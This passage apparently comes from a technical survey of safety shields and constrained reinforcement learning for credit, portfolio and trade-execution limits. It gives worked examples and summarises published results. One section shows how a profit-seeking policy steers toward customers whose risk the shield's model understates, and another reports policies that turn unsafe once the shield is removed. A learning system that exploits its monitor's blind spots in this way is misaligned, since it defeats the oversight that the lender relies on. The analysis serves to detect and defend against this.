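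In Pranger and Könighofer's version, the risk of an action is

risk(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

where m(s′) is the lowest breach probability that any policy could achieve from the next state s′. The shield allows the action if this risk is at most a threshold δ. When no action passes, it allows only the least risky. If the probabilities are unknown, the model can treat the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst move.

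They tested the masking version on two small grid worlds, with five runs per setting. In one, a robot could slip into lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded robot earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents, while an unshielded robot eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In the other, a shielded robot reached its goal and consistently escaped a pursuer, which an unshielded one never learned to avoid. The software has to list every state, so it only works for small models. A small model may be enough for an exposure limit, because the card-book shield needs only D and U. In steps of 1 million each, these give about 10,000 states, whatever the number of customers.

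The shield applies the threshold to each action separately, assuming that the safest policy takes over afterwards. A lender's policy can instead take another permitted risk the next month. If each of twelve monthly decisions adds a 1% chance of a breach, each passes a 1% threshold, but the chance of a breach during the year is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11.4%.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, March 2025) solves this by adding the remaining permitted probability q to the state. With each action, the policy also decides how much of q to assign to each possible next state. The average of these amounts, weighted by the probability of each state, must be at most q, and no state may receive less than its own minimum risk m(s′).

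Suppose the lender's remaining risk limit for the year is a 1% chance of a breach, and an action leads to a weak economy with probability 0.1 and a normal one with probability 0.9. Even the safest policy has a 4% chance of a breach in the weak economy, which contributes 0.1 × 4% = 0.4% to the total. The chance of a breach in the normal economy can therefore be at most 0.6% / 0.9, or about 0.67%. The shield blocks any action for which even the safest policy's chance of a breach, averaged over the next states, exceeds 1%.

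The shield guarantees that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays at or below the chosen level, throughout training and in use. This guarantee requires a finite model with correct transition probabilities for everything relevant to safety, and estimates of m(s′) that are never too low. The usual method updates its estimates repeatedly and approaches m(s′) from below, so stopping it early would make the shield too permissive. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that also computes an upper bound.

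The shield was compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO in six simulated environments, including a Pac-Man game whose safety model had more than 100,000 states. PPO with the shield stayed within its safety limit throughout and collected more reward than the other two safe-learning methods in every environment. The runs lasted at most 500,000 steps, so the slower methods might have caught up with more training. The shield slowed learning considerably in two bridge-crossing tasks, where the quickest route was unsafe.

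### Learning the risk model: ProSh

A lender rarely has correct transition probabilities for its customers. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, October 2025) replaces the known model with a cost critic, a neural network that learns from experience to estimate the lowest future cost achievable after each action. Its method, ProSh, enforces an expected-cost constraint and adds to the state a risk budget, the expected cost that the policy may still incur.

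ProSh changes the probabilities of actions instead of ruling actions out. If the policy's planned mix of actions would exceed the budget, the shield blends in the action that the critic rates safest, with just enough weight to bring the expected cost back within it. For the two-policy lender, the aggressive policy has an expected loss of 5 million, the cautious one 1 million, and the budget is 2 million. If the trained policy always proposes the aggressive option, the shield gives the cautious one a weight of

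(5 − 2) / (5 − 1) = 0.75

and the expected loss is exactly 2 million. A shield that blocks every action with a possible breach would never use the aggressive policy, and would lose the earnings that the limit allows.

Now suppose the critic was trained on data with few downturns and estimates the aggressive policy's expected loss at 3 million. The weight falls to (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5. The true expected loss of the mixed policy is then 3 million, which is 50% over the budget, but the shield's log records it as 2 million.

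Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound the damage from such errors. The expected discounted cost is at most

budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action and γ is the discount factor for costs. At a monthly γ of 0.99, the allowance for error is 200 times Δ. An error of 10,000 in one corner of the card book could in theory add 2 million. The bound holds during training, but it offers little protection early on, when the critic has seen least. The proof that ProSh can still find the best policy also covers only deterministic environments, in which each action has one certain result. Customers are nothing like that.

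The tests used six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three random seeds. ProSh stayed within the cost limit throughout training on two velocity tasks, and after a few steps on two tasks in which a robot circles inside a boundary. It was less reliable on the two hardest navigation tasks, where its average cost was close to or below the limit but some runs exceeded it. Multiplier methods and CPO breached the limit more on most tasks, sometimes with higher rewards. PPO with the remaining budget included in the state was the safest method on those two navigation tasks but earned almost no reward.

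### Checking that there is a way back

A different design relies on a backup controller, a simple and trusted rule that can return the system to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, February 2026) describes a shield that checks before each step whether the backup could still recover the system after the policy's next action.

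The shield predicts what would happen if the policy took its action and the backup then ran for up to N steps. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of uncertainty for each prediction. If the whole range stays safe and ends inside a region where the backup can keep the system indefinitely, the shield allows the policy's action. Otherwise the backup takes over. For the card book, the backup would be to grant no further limits, and the shield would again only need to check whether drawn and unused limits together exceed 100 million.

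The method guarantees a minimum probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps, provided that the backup works, a region has already been proven safe, the dynamics are smooth and the uncertainty ranges are accurate. The tolerance for each step adds up, so one in 10,000 per step becomes 10% over 1,000 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten control tasks with five runs each. The table gives the average reward at the end of training, with the measured probability of staying safe in brackets.

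| Task | Recovery shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing at a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Harder obstacle course | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 (100%) | 22.9 (97%) | 22.9 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The perfect safety figures are from the end of training. The shielded system did break limits earlier, before the model had enough data. On the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the 1,000 points came entirely from the backup controller and none came from the learned policy.

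The method assumes that uncertainty is roughly normal, with negligible skew, which fits credit particularly badly. Under the aggressive policy, the two-policy lender loses 100 million in one year out of twenty and nothing otherwise. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread gives a 99.99% probability that the loss is below about 86 million, so this shield would treat a one-in-twenty event as practically impossible.

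### How a policy finds the shield's blind spots

A risk model can be accurate on average and still fail as a shield, because the policy chooses which customers the model is applied to. In an invented example, a shield allows loans with a predicted default rate of at most 5%. Three groups of 1,000 applicants all have a predicted rate of 4%, and each default costs 500.

| Group | True default rate | Income per loan | Profit after losses |
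|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 40 | 35 |
| B | 4% | 60 | 40 |
| C | 7% | 90 | 55 |

The prediction is correct for the applicants as a whole. If the lender funded 1,000 of them at random, it would expect 40 defaults. But a policy trained to maximize profit learns to lend to group C and gets 70 defaults, well over the 50 that the limit implies. This can happen without the policy detecting the error in the risk model, because it can learn that these customers are profitable, perhaps from data that the risk model doesn't use. Riskier borrowers often bring in more income, as So's card figures showed, so among people with the same score, the most profitable may well be those whose risk the score understates.

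Putting losses in the reward does not prevent this, since group C earns the most even after losses. The shield also never intervenes, because every loan has a predicted rate of 4%. The intervention rate can otherwise serve as an alarm after release, but here it would be low and look reassuring.

This is also why the largest error matters in ProSh's bound. Even if the average error is small, the policy can shift toward situations where the error is greatest.

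The lender can detect the problem by comparing predicted and actual defaults among the loans that the policy chose, grouped by month of approval. A sudden change in the kind of customer approved can warn the lender long before the defaults occur. The lender can then retrain the risk model on the newer loans, or have the shield use a cautious estimate, such as the upper end of the model's error range, instead of the central one. Capping each group at a third of lending would bring the default rate in the example back to 4%, but someone would have to identify the groups, because the risk model has not done so.

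### Training with the shield or adding it later

A lender can run the shield throughout training or attach it to a finished policy. The shield can replace unsafe actions in both cases, and Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the policy does not need any information about the shield. The guarantee is the same either way for limits that the shield can calculate exactly, but the policy's earnings and its behaviour without the shield may differ considerably.

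Adding a shield only after training can make a sensible plan unprofitable. Suppose a policy trained without a shield pays each new customer a bonus of 40, because it later raises their credit limit to 15,000 and the lender then earns 100 from them. The new shield caps limits at 10,000, at which the lender earns only 30 per customer. The policy still pays the bonus, so the lender loses 10 per customer. If the shield had been active during training, the policy could have learned not to pay the bonus.

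By contrast, a policy trained with the shield on may come to rely on it. If the shield cuts every excessive limit to 10,000, proposals of 11,000 and 50,000 bring the same reward, so training doesn't discourage the larger one. If the lender later raises the cap to 20,000, the policy may immediately start granting limits of 20,000, even though it never granted one that high in training. Similarly, a policy trained with masking never experiences the results of forbidden actions, so its preferences among them may be arbitrary once the mask is removed.

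Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to handle training when the shield replaces an unsafe action. The first gives the proposed action the reward earned by its replacement, so the final policy may well still propose unsafe actions. The second penalises the unsafe proposal, which teaches the policy to avoid it but does not guarantee that it will. They conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases.

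Goodall and Belardinelli's results support this. Their program trained its policy in simulation without the shield and ended each run at the first unsafe step, which should have discouraged reliance on the shield. Even so, the finished policy was unsafe without it.

For most lenders, training with the shield on and a modest penalty for each intervention seems the better choice. The training log should list the penalty separately from credit losses, so that a fall in reward isn't mistaken for a rise in defaults. Before release, the lender can run the policy in a simulator with the shield on, with it off, and with a higher cap. If breaches are frequent with the shield off, any shield outage is dangerous, and the system should refuse new credit whenever the shield fails to respond.

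## Penalties and shields compared on portfolio and trading limits

Portfolios are a good place to compare penalties with shields because many of their limits apply to what they hold. A computer can check proposed holdings against those limits before any trade. Large investors put such limits in a mandate, in which the client and the portfolio manager agree, for example, on the minimum and maximum share of the money to put in equities.

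Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, tested whether a policy can learn to obey a mandate without a shield. Their portfolio held five equity funds, three bond funds and two funds in gold and silver. The policy chose new weights every day and had to invest all the money, without borrowing or betting on falling prices. Six rules applied, with thresholds that depended on the market regime.

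| Rule | Bull market | Bear market | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest concentration | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Least in equities | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| Most in equities | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Least in bonds | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Most in bonds | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Least in commodities | 0% | 5% | 15% |

Concentration is the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.1 for ten equal holdings and 1 if everything is in one fund. No fixed portfolio meets all the rules, because they require at least 40% in equities in a bull market and allow at most 30% in a crisis.

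A hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from observed data, used eight measures of market stress to label each day's regime. Most of the learners received this label as part of their input. They trained on data from June 2005 to the end of 2020, and the test ran from January 2021 to May 2026. A test day counted as a violation if the portfolio broke any of that day's rules by any amount.

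### Training on the probability of compliance

All the learners used PPO. Two had no safety term, and one of these also lacked the regime label. A third had a fixed penalty for violations subtracted from its reward. The new method left the reward alone and added a term to the training loss, the quantity that PPO minimises:

loss = PPO loss − λ · log P

P is an estimate of the probability that the policy's own portfolio obeys the mandate. The program draws eight portfolios from the current policy, scores each one between 0 and 1, and averages the scores to get P. A score is close to 1 if the portfolio meets every rule and drops smoothly towards 0 as the portfolio moves past a threshold. The extra term is 0.11λ when P is 0.9 and 2.3λ when P is 0.1.

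With a reward penalty, PPO has to estimate from noisy returns which change in the portfolio weights would have avoided the penalty. The mandate's rules are formulas in those weights, so the new method can calculate directly which way to move each one. It stops adjusting the weights for a rule once that rule holds with a margin of two percentage points.

The table gives averages over five random seeds for the learners, with λ at 0.15 for the new method.

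| Strategy | Days in violation | Crisis days in violation | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without the regime label | 96.2% | 100% | 115.7% | 0.76 |
| PPO with the regime label | 97.9% | 98.1% | 92.2% | 0.69 |
| PPO with a reward penalty | 33.4% | 56.5% | 58.7% | 0.74 |
| PPO trained on the probability of compliance | 4.8% | 25.2% | 39.8% | 0.60 |
| Equal weights every day | 7.2% | 100% | 69.5% | 0.88 |
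| Equal weights projected into the permitted region | 0% | 0% | 58.1% | 0.80 |

The new method clearly beat the reward penalty on compliance. But the published comparison includes six values of λ and only one penalty weight, 0.1, with no learned multiplier. Results in the robot experiments depended heavily on the multiplier, so a better-tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap. Violations levelled off near 5% once λ rose above about 0.03.

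### The simple rule that did better

The last row of the table is as important as the 4.8%. It reports a rule that involves no learning. The rule starts from equal weights and, if they break the current limits, moves to the nearest permitted portfolio. Equal weights put 50% in equities, 30% in bonds and 20% in commodities, which satisfies both the bull and bear limits, so the portfolio changes only in a crisis, when it holds 6% in each equity fund and 14% in each of the others.

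The results in this table give an investor no reason to choose a constrained learner over the rule. The rule had no violations and a better Sharpe ratio than every constrained learner. Its total return was well above the new method's and almost the same as that of the reward penalty, which broke the mandate on a third of days.

An equal-weight portfolio without any correction broke the mandate on only 7.2% of days, all in crises, so the fall in the share of days in breach from 96% to 4.8% is less impressive than it sounds. The unconstrained learners broke the mandate so often partly because they put too much into a few funds, breaking the concentration limit on 61% to 87% of days.

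Yıldız and colleagues asked whether a policy could comply by itself, so they present the rule as a reference for outside enforcement. They also point out that the test period favoured equities, which the mandate restricts. Past returns were a poor guide to test performance. Holding the permitted portfolio with the best training Sharpe ratio for each regime returned only 31% in the test, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.51. The tests left out trading costs, which would have reduced the unconstrained learners' returns most because those learners traded far more.

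### Violations in a crisis

At a λ of 0.15, about 24 of the new method's 65 or so violations fell on the 97 crisis days among the roughly 1,350 test days, a far higher rate than on other days. The crisis violations came from holding too much in equities. In bull markets, the policy instead held too little in equities or too much in bonds.

Yıldız and colleagues attribute roughly a third of the crisis violations to late detection of the regime. At a λ of 0.10, the policy was in violation on 25.6% of days within the first three after a switch to crisis, and on 12.4% of later crisis days. The early days total only 18 on average, so they contain four or five of the roughly fourteen violations. Some of these would have happened anyway at the later rate, so the excess is closer to two or three violations, or about a sixth of the total.

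Late detection is also an odd explanation for violations counted this way. The same label selects the rules and goes to the policy, so a late label delays the stricter rules too. The policy's six-day input may be a better explanation, because on the first day labelled a crisis, five of its six labels still show the old regime.

The violation count doesn't reflect the effect of late detection, because a portfolio with 50% in equities counts as compliant until the model declares a crisis, however far prices have already fallen. The simple rule's perfect compliance record has the same weakness.

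### When one portfolio satisfies every regime

In an earlier version of the mandate, the learned policies barely changed their weights between regimes. The permitted regions overlapped, so a policy could settle on one portfolio that was allowed in all of them. To test this explanation, Yıldız and colleagues changed the thresholds step by step from those in the table above to a single set for all regimes. The difference in equity holdings between regimes shrank from 26 percentage points to one, and violations fell from 4.8% to zero.

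Part of that fall happened because the crisis rules became looser. They allowed 6.4% of all possible portfolios at the start and 44% at the end.

A small change to a mandate can create such an overlap. If the bull-market minimum for equities were 30% instead of 40%, a portfolio with 30% in equities, 40% in bonds and 30% in commodities would meet the limits in every regime, provided that it spread the money within each group. A policy could always hold this portfolio and comply with the mandate while ignoring the regime. The client may be happy with that, but if the client expects the portfolio to become more defensive in a crisis, the manager should check before training whether one portfolio meets the limits in every regime. A standard solver can do this almost instantly.

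### Why the trained policy still needs a shield

Yıldız and colleagues call a runtime shield "non-negotiable" in production, because a mandate breach is serious whatever the portfolio earns. They also argue for training the learner to comply, so that the shield has less to correct. When the new method broke an equity, bond or commodity limit, the typical breach was 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the unconstrained learners. Their argument makes sense, but they did not test any learner behind a shield, so their results don't show whether the combination would earn more than the simple rule.

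The 4.8% also applies only when the policy uses its average action. If it samples actions at random, as it does in training, it breaks the rules more often.

Some limits can be built into the policy so that it cannot produce a portfolio that breaks them. *Simplex Decomposition for Portfolio Allocation Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Winkel, Strauß and colleagues, 2024) does this for two limits at a time. Suppose a portfolio must have at least 30% in one group of shares and at least 50% in another, and the groups don't overlap. The policy divides 30% of the money within the first group, 50% within the second and the remaining 20% among all assets, so every portfolio it produces meets both minimums.

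The experiments used 100 random pairs of limits on technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 shares. In simulation, the method's average annual return was 32.7%, against 30.5% for the best of three penalty-type methods. On actual prices from 2021, it was 55.2% against 52.2%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. More than two limits would need a more complicated division.

### Limits on estimated losses

The augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the usual multiplier, has better reported results. *Augmented Lagrangian Risk-constrained Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization (Student Abstract)* (Enkhsaikhan and Jo, 2025) combined it with DDPG and reported no violations in testing.

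| Method | Violations | Average annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, maximising return | 154 | 40.3% | 0.28 |
| PPO, maximising the Sharpe ratio | 187 | 26.6% | 0.22 |
| TRPO, maximising the Sharpe ratio | 93 | 26.8% | 0.39 |
| Bayesian policy gradient, a risk-averse method | 28 | 33.0% | 0.34 |
| DDPG with the augmented Lagrangian | 0 | 35.7% | 0.34 |

A violation here means that the portfolio's estimated value at risk exceeded the investor's limit. The program estimates value at risk from past returns, and a neural network learns to predict that estimate for each proposed portfolio. If the limit is a daily loss of 2% at the 95% level, a portfolio at the limit loses more than 2% on about 50 days in 1,000, even when the estimate is exactly right. None of those days counts as a violation. If the estimate is too low, such losses are more frequent but still don't count as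 violations.

Enkhsaikhan and Jo do not name the assets, the test dates, the limit or the number of test days, so readers can't convert the counts into rates. The three ordinary learners' objectives were returns or Sharpe ratios and did not include the limit, so it is no surprise that they exceeded it. Removing the multiplier, the squared penalty or both reduced performance to 96%, 94% and 89% of the full method's, respectively, but those figures don't show which part prevented the violations. The result is promising, but it is weak evidence for relying on training alone.

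A shield can also enforce a limit on predicted losses. Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi (2026) built one for a portfolio of nine US sector funds and cash in *Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty*, and tested it on data from 2019 to 2023. Each day, a language model scores the news for signs of stress, and the system turns the scores into a set of possible bad market moves. It sizes the set from past errors, aiming to include the next day's actual returns 90% of the time. If the portfolio's worst loss across the set exceeds a budget, the shield replaces the portfolio with the nearest one that stays within the budget.

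PPO exceeded the budget on 4.05% of days without the shield and never with it. Adding the shield lowered the annual return from 12.7% to 11.7%.

However, the budget is unusually loose. It is always at least 1.03 times the worst loss predicted for yesterday's portfolio using today's news. Keeping the same portfolio therefore always passes this check, however bad the news is, and the permitted loss can rise by 3% a day. If no portfolio meets all the limits, the system also increases the budget, up to doubling it. A lender that copied this design would need to set a fixed cap on the budget.

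### A shield for selling shares

Trading a large order involves limits on the trades themselves. In *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, Borjigin and He (2025) trained a PPO policy to sell 100,000 shares in a day across two simulated exchanges. Every minute, the policy chose how many shares to offer on each exchange and the lowest price to accept. It could sell at most 10% of each exchange's estimated volume and could not set a price too far below the best bid. The shield reduced oversized orders and raised prices that were too low.

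Each strategy was tested on the same 100 simulated days. Cost is the shortfall against the starting price, in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

| Strategy | Cost | Largest share of a minute's volume | Violations per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the shield | 2.15 | 9.8% | 0 |
| PPO without the shield | 2.05 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| Sales in proportion to expected volume | 2.45 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Equal sales every minute | 2.80 | 10.0% | 0 |
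| Immediate sale | 5.50 | about 100% | 0 |

The shield cost 0.1 basis points, or 100 on an order worth 10 million, but the difference was not statistically significant. Here the learner also beat two simple strategies that obeyed the limits, although it was tested in the same kind of simulator it had trained in.

The last row casts doubt on the violation column, because it records no violations for a strategy that sells about 100% of a minute's volume under a 10% cap. Perhaps Borjigin and He did not apply the count to that strategy, but they should have, because a strategy that obviously breaks the limit is the easiest test of whether the counter works. They planned cryptographic proofs of compliance but only emulated that step, so they have no actual proofs to settle the matter.

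When the shield was switched off partway through a run, the policy soon tried to sell about 20% of a minute's volume, even though it had been penalized for excessive orders throughout training. This agrees with the earlier robot results, in which a policy was unsafe without its shield.

A shield is also less certain to enforce a volume cap than a limit on portfolio weights, because it has to forecast the volume. Under a 10% cap, if the forecast for the next minute is 10,000 shares, the shield allows an order of 1,000. If only 6,000 trade, the order is nearly 17% of the total. A strict cap can also make it impossible to complete the order. With the same 10% cap, selling 100,000 shares in a day requires a market volume of at least a million. Borjigin and He did not test a day on which the order could not be completed.

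### What counted as a violation

| Test | A violation means | Data | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment mandate | The weights break a rule for the detected regime | Market prices, 2021 to May 2026 | Unconstrained PPO, a reward penalty and simple rules |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Estimated value at risk exceeds the limit | Unnamed assets and dates | Four other learning methods |
| News-based shield | Predicted worst loss exceeds the day's budget | Market prices, 2019 to 2023 | The same kind of policy without the shield |
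| Trade execution | An order breaks the volume or price limit | 100 simulated days | PPO without the shield and simple schedules |

The violation rates in these tests are not comparable. A rate of 4.8% on the mandate may be a better result than zero on an estimated risk limit, because anyone can check the mandate by recalculating portfolio weights, while the zero depends on the model that estimated the risk.

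### From portfolios to loans and payments

The mandate result applies most directly to limits that a firm can calculate before it acts, such as a lender's maximum credit limit per customer or a payment firm's cap on the value it approves for a new merchant each day. Training on the probability of compliance could reduce how often a shield has to intervene to enforce these limits. The lender should also test its existing rules with the same shield, as the mandate study did with equal weights, because there is little reason to use a learned policy that earns no more than those rules.

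Default and fraud limits are closer to the tests with estimated losses, because a firm can check only its predictions before approval.

Lenders also adjust their portfolios more slowly than funds. A fund can cut its equity holdings from 50% to 30% in a day by selling, while a lender usually has to wait for customers to repay. Suppose half of a loan book is in a risky segment, customers there repay 3% of the remaining balance each month, and new lending elsewhere keeps the total constant. If the lender stops all new lending to that segment, it needs 17 months to bring the share down to 30%. A limit that tightens in a downturn must therefore take effect early or leave a wide margin.

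Credit policies are also harder to test than portfolio policies. Yıldız and colleagues assume that the portfolio is too small to move prices, so they can run any policy through the same price history. But a customer with a higher credit limit may borrow more, which changes the history. A refused loan also leaves no repayment record, whereas a fund's return is recorded even if the policy did not hold the fund.

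## Learning and testing from past decisions and limited trials

A lender usually has to train and test a new policy on the outcomes of its own past decisions, which is called offline learning. Letting the program experiment on live customers is slow, and every mistake costs money. A payment firm gets its answers sooner, but if its program approves suspicious payments as an experiment, the firm loses money on the fraudulent ones.

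### What the records leave out

The most obvious gap is selective labels, the missing outcomes of refused loans and blocked payments. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) assembled 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American lending platform. Only 53,367 became loans with a known outcome. Another 180,903 applicants had a credit score below 660, and the platform lent to none of them. More years of data from the same approval process would add no information about how such applicants repay.

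Lenders usually train their scoring models only on accepted cases, according to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019). Reject inference instead adds estimated outcomes for refused applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) lists the usual techniques, such as extrapolating from the accepted cases or giving some of them more weight. These estimates are guesses about people who may be unlike anyone in the data. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) has better evidence on refused mortgage applicants because it checks whether they defaulted on other kinds of credit. Such substitute evidence rarely exists for blocked payments, which is why eBay's researchers had to build reject inference into their reward.

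Mansouri's approach is to calculate how wrong the guess could be. Take applicants who look identical in the records, and let p be the default rate among those the lender approved. Suppose the odds of default among the refused differ from the odds among the approved by at most a factor Γ. The default rate among the refused then lies between

p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

With p at 3% and Γ at 2, the default rate among declined applicants is between 1.5% and 5.8%. If the lender approved 70% of these applicants, the default rate for the whole group is between 2.6% and 3.8%. A 3% limit falls inside that range, and more records would not change that, because someone has to choose Γ from knowledge outside the data.

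Ignoring refused applicants can also reverse a comparison between models. Mansouri compared three loan-default models by their average prediction error in the worst 5% of cases. The model with the lowest error on accepted loans (0.661) had the highest estimated error for all applicants (0.813, against 0.805 and 0.733 for the other two). The estimates for all applicants are good evidence that the ranking on accepted loans can't settle which model is best, but they are weak evidence of which one is, because they extrapolate to scores at which the platform never lent.

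Selective labels are much less of a problem when the new policy is stricter than the old one. If it approves only people whom the old policy also approved, the records contain the outcome of every loan it would make. If a lender wants to approve more people, the records lack outcomes for those the old policy rejected.

Delays in observing defaults cause a different error. Suppose a lender writes 1,000 loans a month, and 3% of them default at an even pace over their first year. If it counts every loan from the past twelve months that is still being paid as good, it finds a default rate of about 1.6% instead of 3%. It should use only loans that are at least a year old, but that means testing the policy on customers and economic conditions from a year or more ago.

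The records may also omit the reasons for past decisions. For example, a staff member may have granted a customer a higher limit after hearing by phone that the customer had a new job, but recorded only the limit. High limits will then look safer in the data than they would be if given to everyone. The credit card records that So used may well have this problem.

Finally, some actions never appear in the records of past decisions. If no customer with a weak credit score ever had a limit above 5,000, any estimate of what would happen at 15,000 comes from the model's assumptions rather than from observed outcomes.

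### Training a policy on old records

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) point out in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that meeting a risk limit can conflict with keeping the new policy close to the old one. The obvious way to train offline under a limit imposes both requirements, using a Lagrange multiplier for the first and a closeness rule for the second. If the old policy had a default rate of 4% and the limit is 3%, a policy that stays close to the old one will also breach the limit. Deleting the unsafe records doesn't solve this, because it also removes some of the most profitable decisions.

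Their own method, CPQ, treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. It works in three steps.

1. A cost critic learns from the records what each action costs in the long run, while another network learns which actions the old policy tended to take in each state. When the new policy proposes something outside that range, the program pushes the critic's estimate above the limit. In their experiments, the target was 1.5 times the limit.
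2. A reward critic learns the long-run reward, but counts future reward only from actions whose estimated cost is within the limit. All others count as zero.
3. The policy learns to maximise this reward, again with zero for any action over the limit.

A proposed limit of 15,000 for a customer with a weak score would therefore fail, whatever the customer's true risk. This protects the lender when it doesn't know the risk, but also prevents it from finding out whether the limit would have been safe.

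Zero works as a penalty for forbidden actions only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. If every familiar action for a struggling borrower loses at least 20, the policy would choose the forbidden action because its score of zero is higher. A lender can avoid this by adding a constant to all rewards before applying the penalty, so that none is negative.

Stationary-distribution correction takes a different route. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, look for the best mix of situations and actions directly, much like the linear program described earlier for small problems. They write the answer as a set of weights on the records:

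w(s, a) = share of the new policy's decisions that are (s, a) / share of the records that are (s, a)

If large limits for weak scores make up 1% of the records and would make up 4% of the new policy's decisions, each such record has a weight of 4. The new policy's expected cost per decision is the average of w · c over the records, where w is a record's weight and c is its cost. Training chooses the weights that maximize reward within the cost limit, with a penalty for departing far from the records. Further multipliers, one for each state, keep the weights consistent with how customers move between states.

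Lee and colleagues found that keeping this cost estimate within the budget can still lead to severe violations once the policy is in use. If the program underestimates every policy's reward by 10%, it still picks the right policy, but if it underestimates every policy's cost by 10%, it breaks the limit. COptiDICE therefore looks for the reweighting of the records that gives the highest cost estimate, within a set distance of the original data, and keeps that estimate within the budget.

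The method assumes that the data include every action in every state, which is rarely true of a lender's records. It also produces weights rather than a policy, so the program must then train a policy to imitate the heavily weighted records. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, prove that this last step can fail even with two states and two actions. In their example, the weights are good enough to identify the best policy, but imitation from a finite sample still returns a worse one with a probability that does not shrink.

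### How much the data must cover

Theorists measure coverage with the same ratio. If a type of decision makes up 10% of a policy's decisions but only 0.5% of the records, the ratio is 20. The lender needs more records as the ratio grows. Deciding which policies the data must cover is hard.

The method in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) needs data that cover every candidate policy, including bad ones that it will reject. In the two-policy lender example, the multiplier rises only when the program calculates that the aggressive policy loses 5 million a year. If the lender has only ever used the cautious policy, its records don't contain that figure, so the program has no reliable basis for adjusting the multiplier.

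With enough coverage, Hong and colleagues' method can guarantee a nearly optimal policy that exceeds the limit only slightly. If it trains with a stricter limit, it can guarantee a nearly optimal policy that stays within the original limit. For example, a lender with a 3% limit might train with a limit of 2.7%.

Ko and colleagues require the records to cover only one optimal policy. Their method, PDOCRL, weights the records, so it does not have to evaluate each unsuitable policy along the way, and it learns the policy directly instead of by imitation. The guarantee still allows a small breach, and halving that breach takes about four times as many records. The method also needs a known upper bound on the optimal policy's coverage ratio, and a lender that hasn't yet found that policy has no obvious way to work out the bound.

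The tests of CPQ and PDOCRL used simulated control tasks, such as moving robots, so they do not show how well either method works with refused applicants, late defaults or missing reasons.

### Estimating the cost of a policy nobody has used

However the lender trained its policy, it needs a separate estimate of the cost before release. Off-policy evaluation makes this estimate from the old policy's records. The basic version, importance weighting, gives more weight to records in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would do:

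estimated cost = (1/n) · Σ ρᵢ · cᵢ

ρᵢ = π_new(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the cost in record i, and ρᵢ is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. Suppose the old policy raised a certain kind of limit for one customer in five at random, and the new policy would raise it for all of them. Each record with an increase gets a weight of 5, the others get zero, and the estimate is the average cost among the increases.

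Suppose the old policy raised the limit for only one customer in 1,000. Among 10,000 records, about ten show an increase, each with a weight of 1,000. If the true default rate after an increase is 4%, there is a 67% chance that none of these customers defaulted, which makes the estimate zero. One default makes it 10%, and two make it 20%. The method is correct on average, but no single estimate can be close to 4%.

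An action that the old policy never took is worse, because the estimator leaves it out without warning. In an invented example, the new policy takes a familiar action for 80% of customers, who default at a rate of 2%, and an untried action for the other 20%, who default at a rate of 10%. The true overall rate is 3.6%, but the records contain only the familiar action, so the estimate is 0.8 × 2% = 1.6%. The only clue is that the weights average 0.8 when they should average about 1. A common variant, which divides by the sum of the weights to reduce noise, would report 2%, and the lender would see the clue only by checking the average weight separately.

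Weights also multiply over time. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of the twelve monthly actions in a customer's record, that record has a weight of 2¹², or 4,096. A few records with weights this large can determine most of the estimate.

A doubly robust estimator adds a model that predicts the cost of each action. It averages the model's predictions for the new policy and then corrects them with the weighted errors on the records:

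estimated cost = (1/n) · Σ [ predicted cost under π_new + ρᵢ · (cᵢ − predicted cost of aᵢ) ]

If either the model or the weights are right, errors in the other do little damage. Neither helps if the old decisions depended on something missing from the records.

*JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) measured that failure in a debt-collection simulator with a million loans per run. Simulated staff choose a text message, an app message, a phone call, a field visit or no contact, and may offer a discount. In some runs, they contact difficult borrowers more intensively for unrecorded reasons. Field visits then look ineffective because they go to people who are unlikely to pay anyway.

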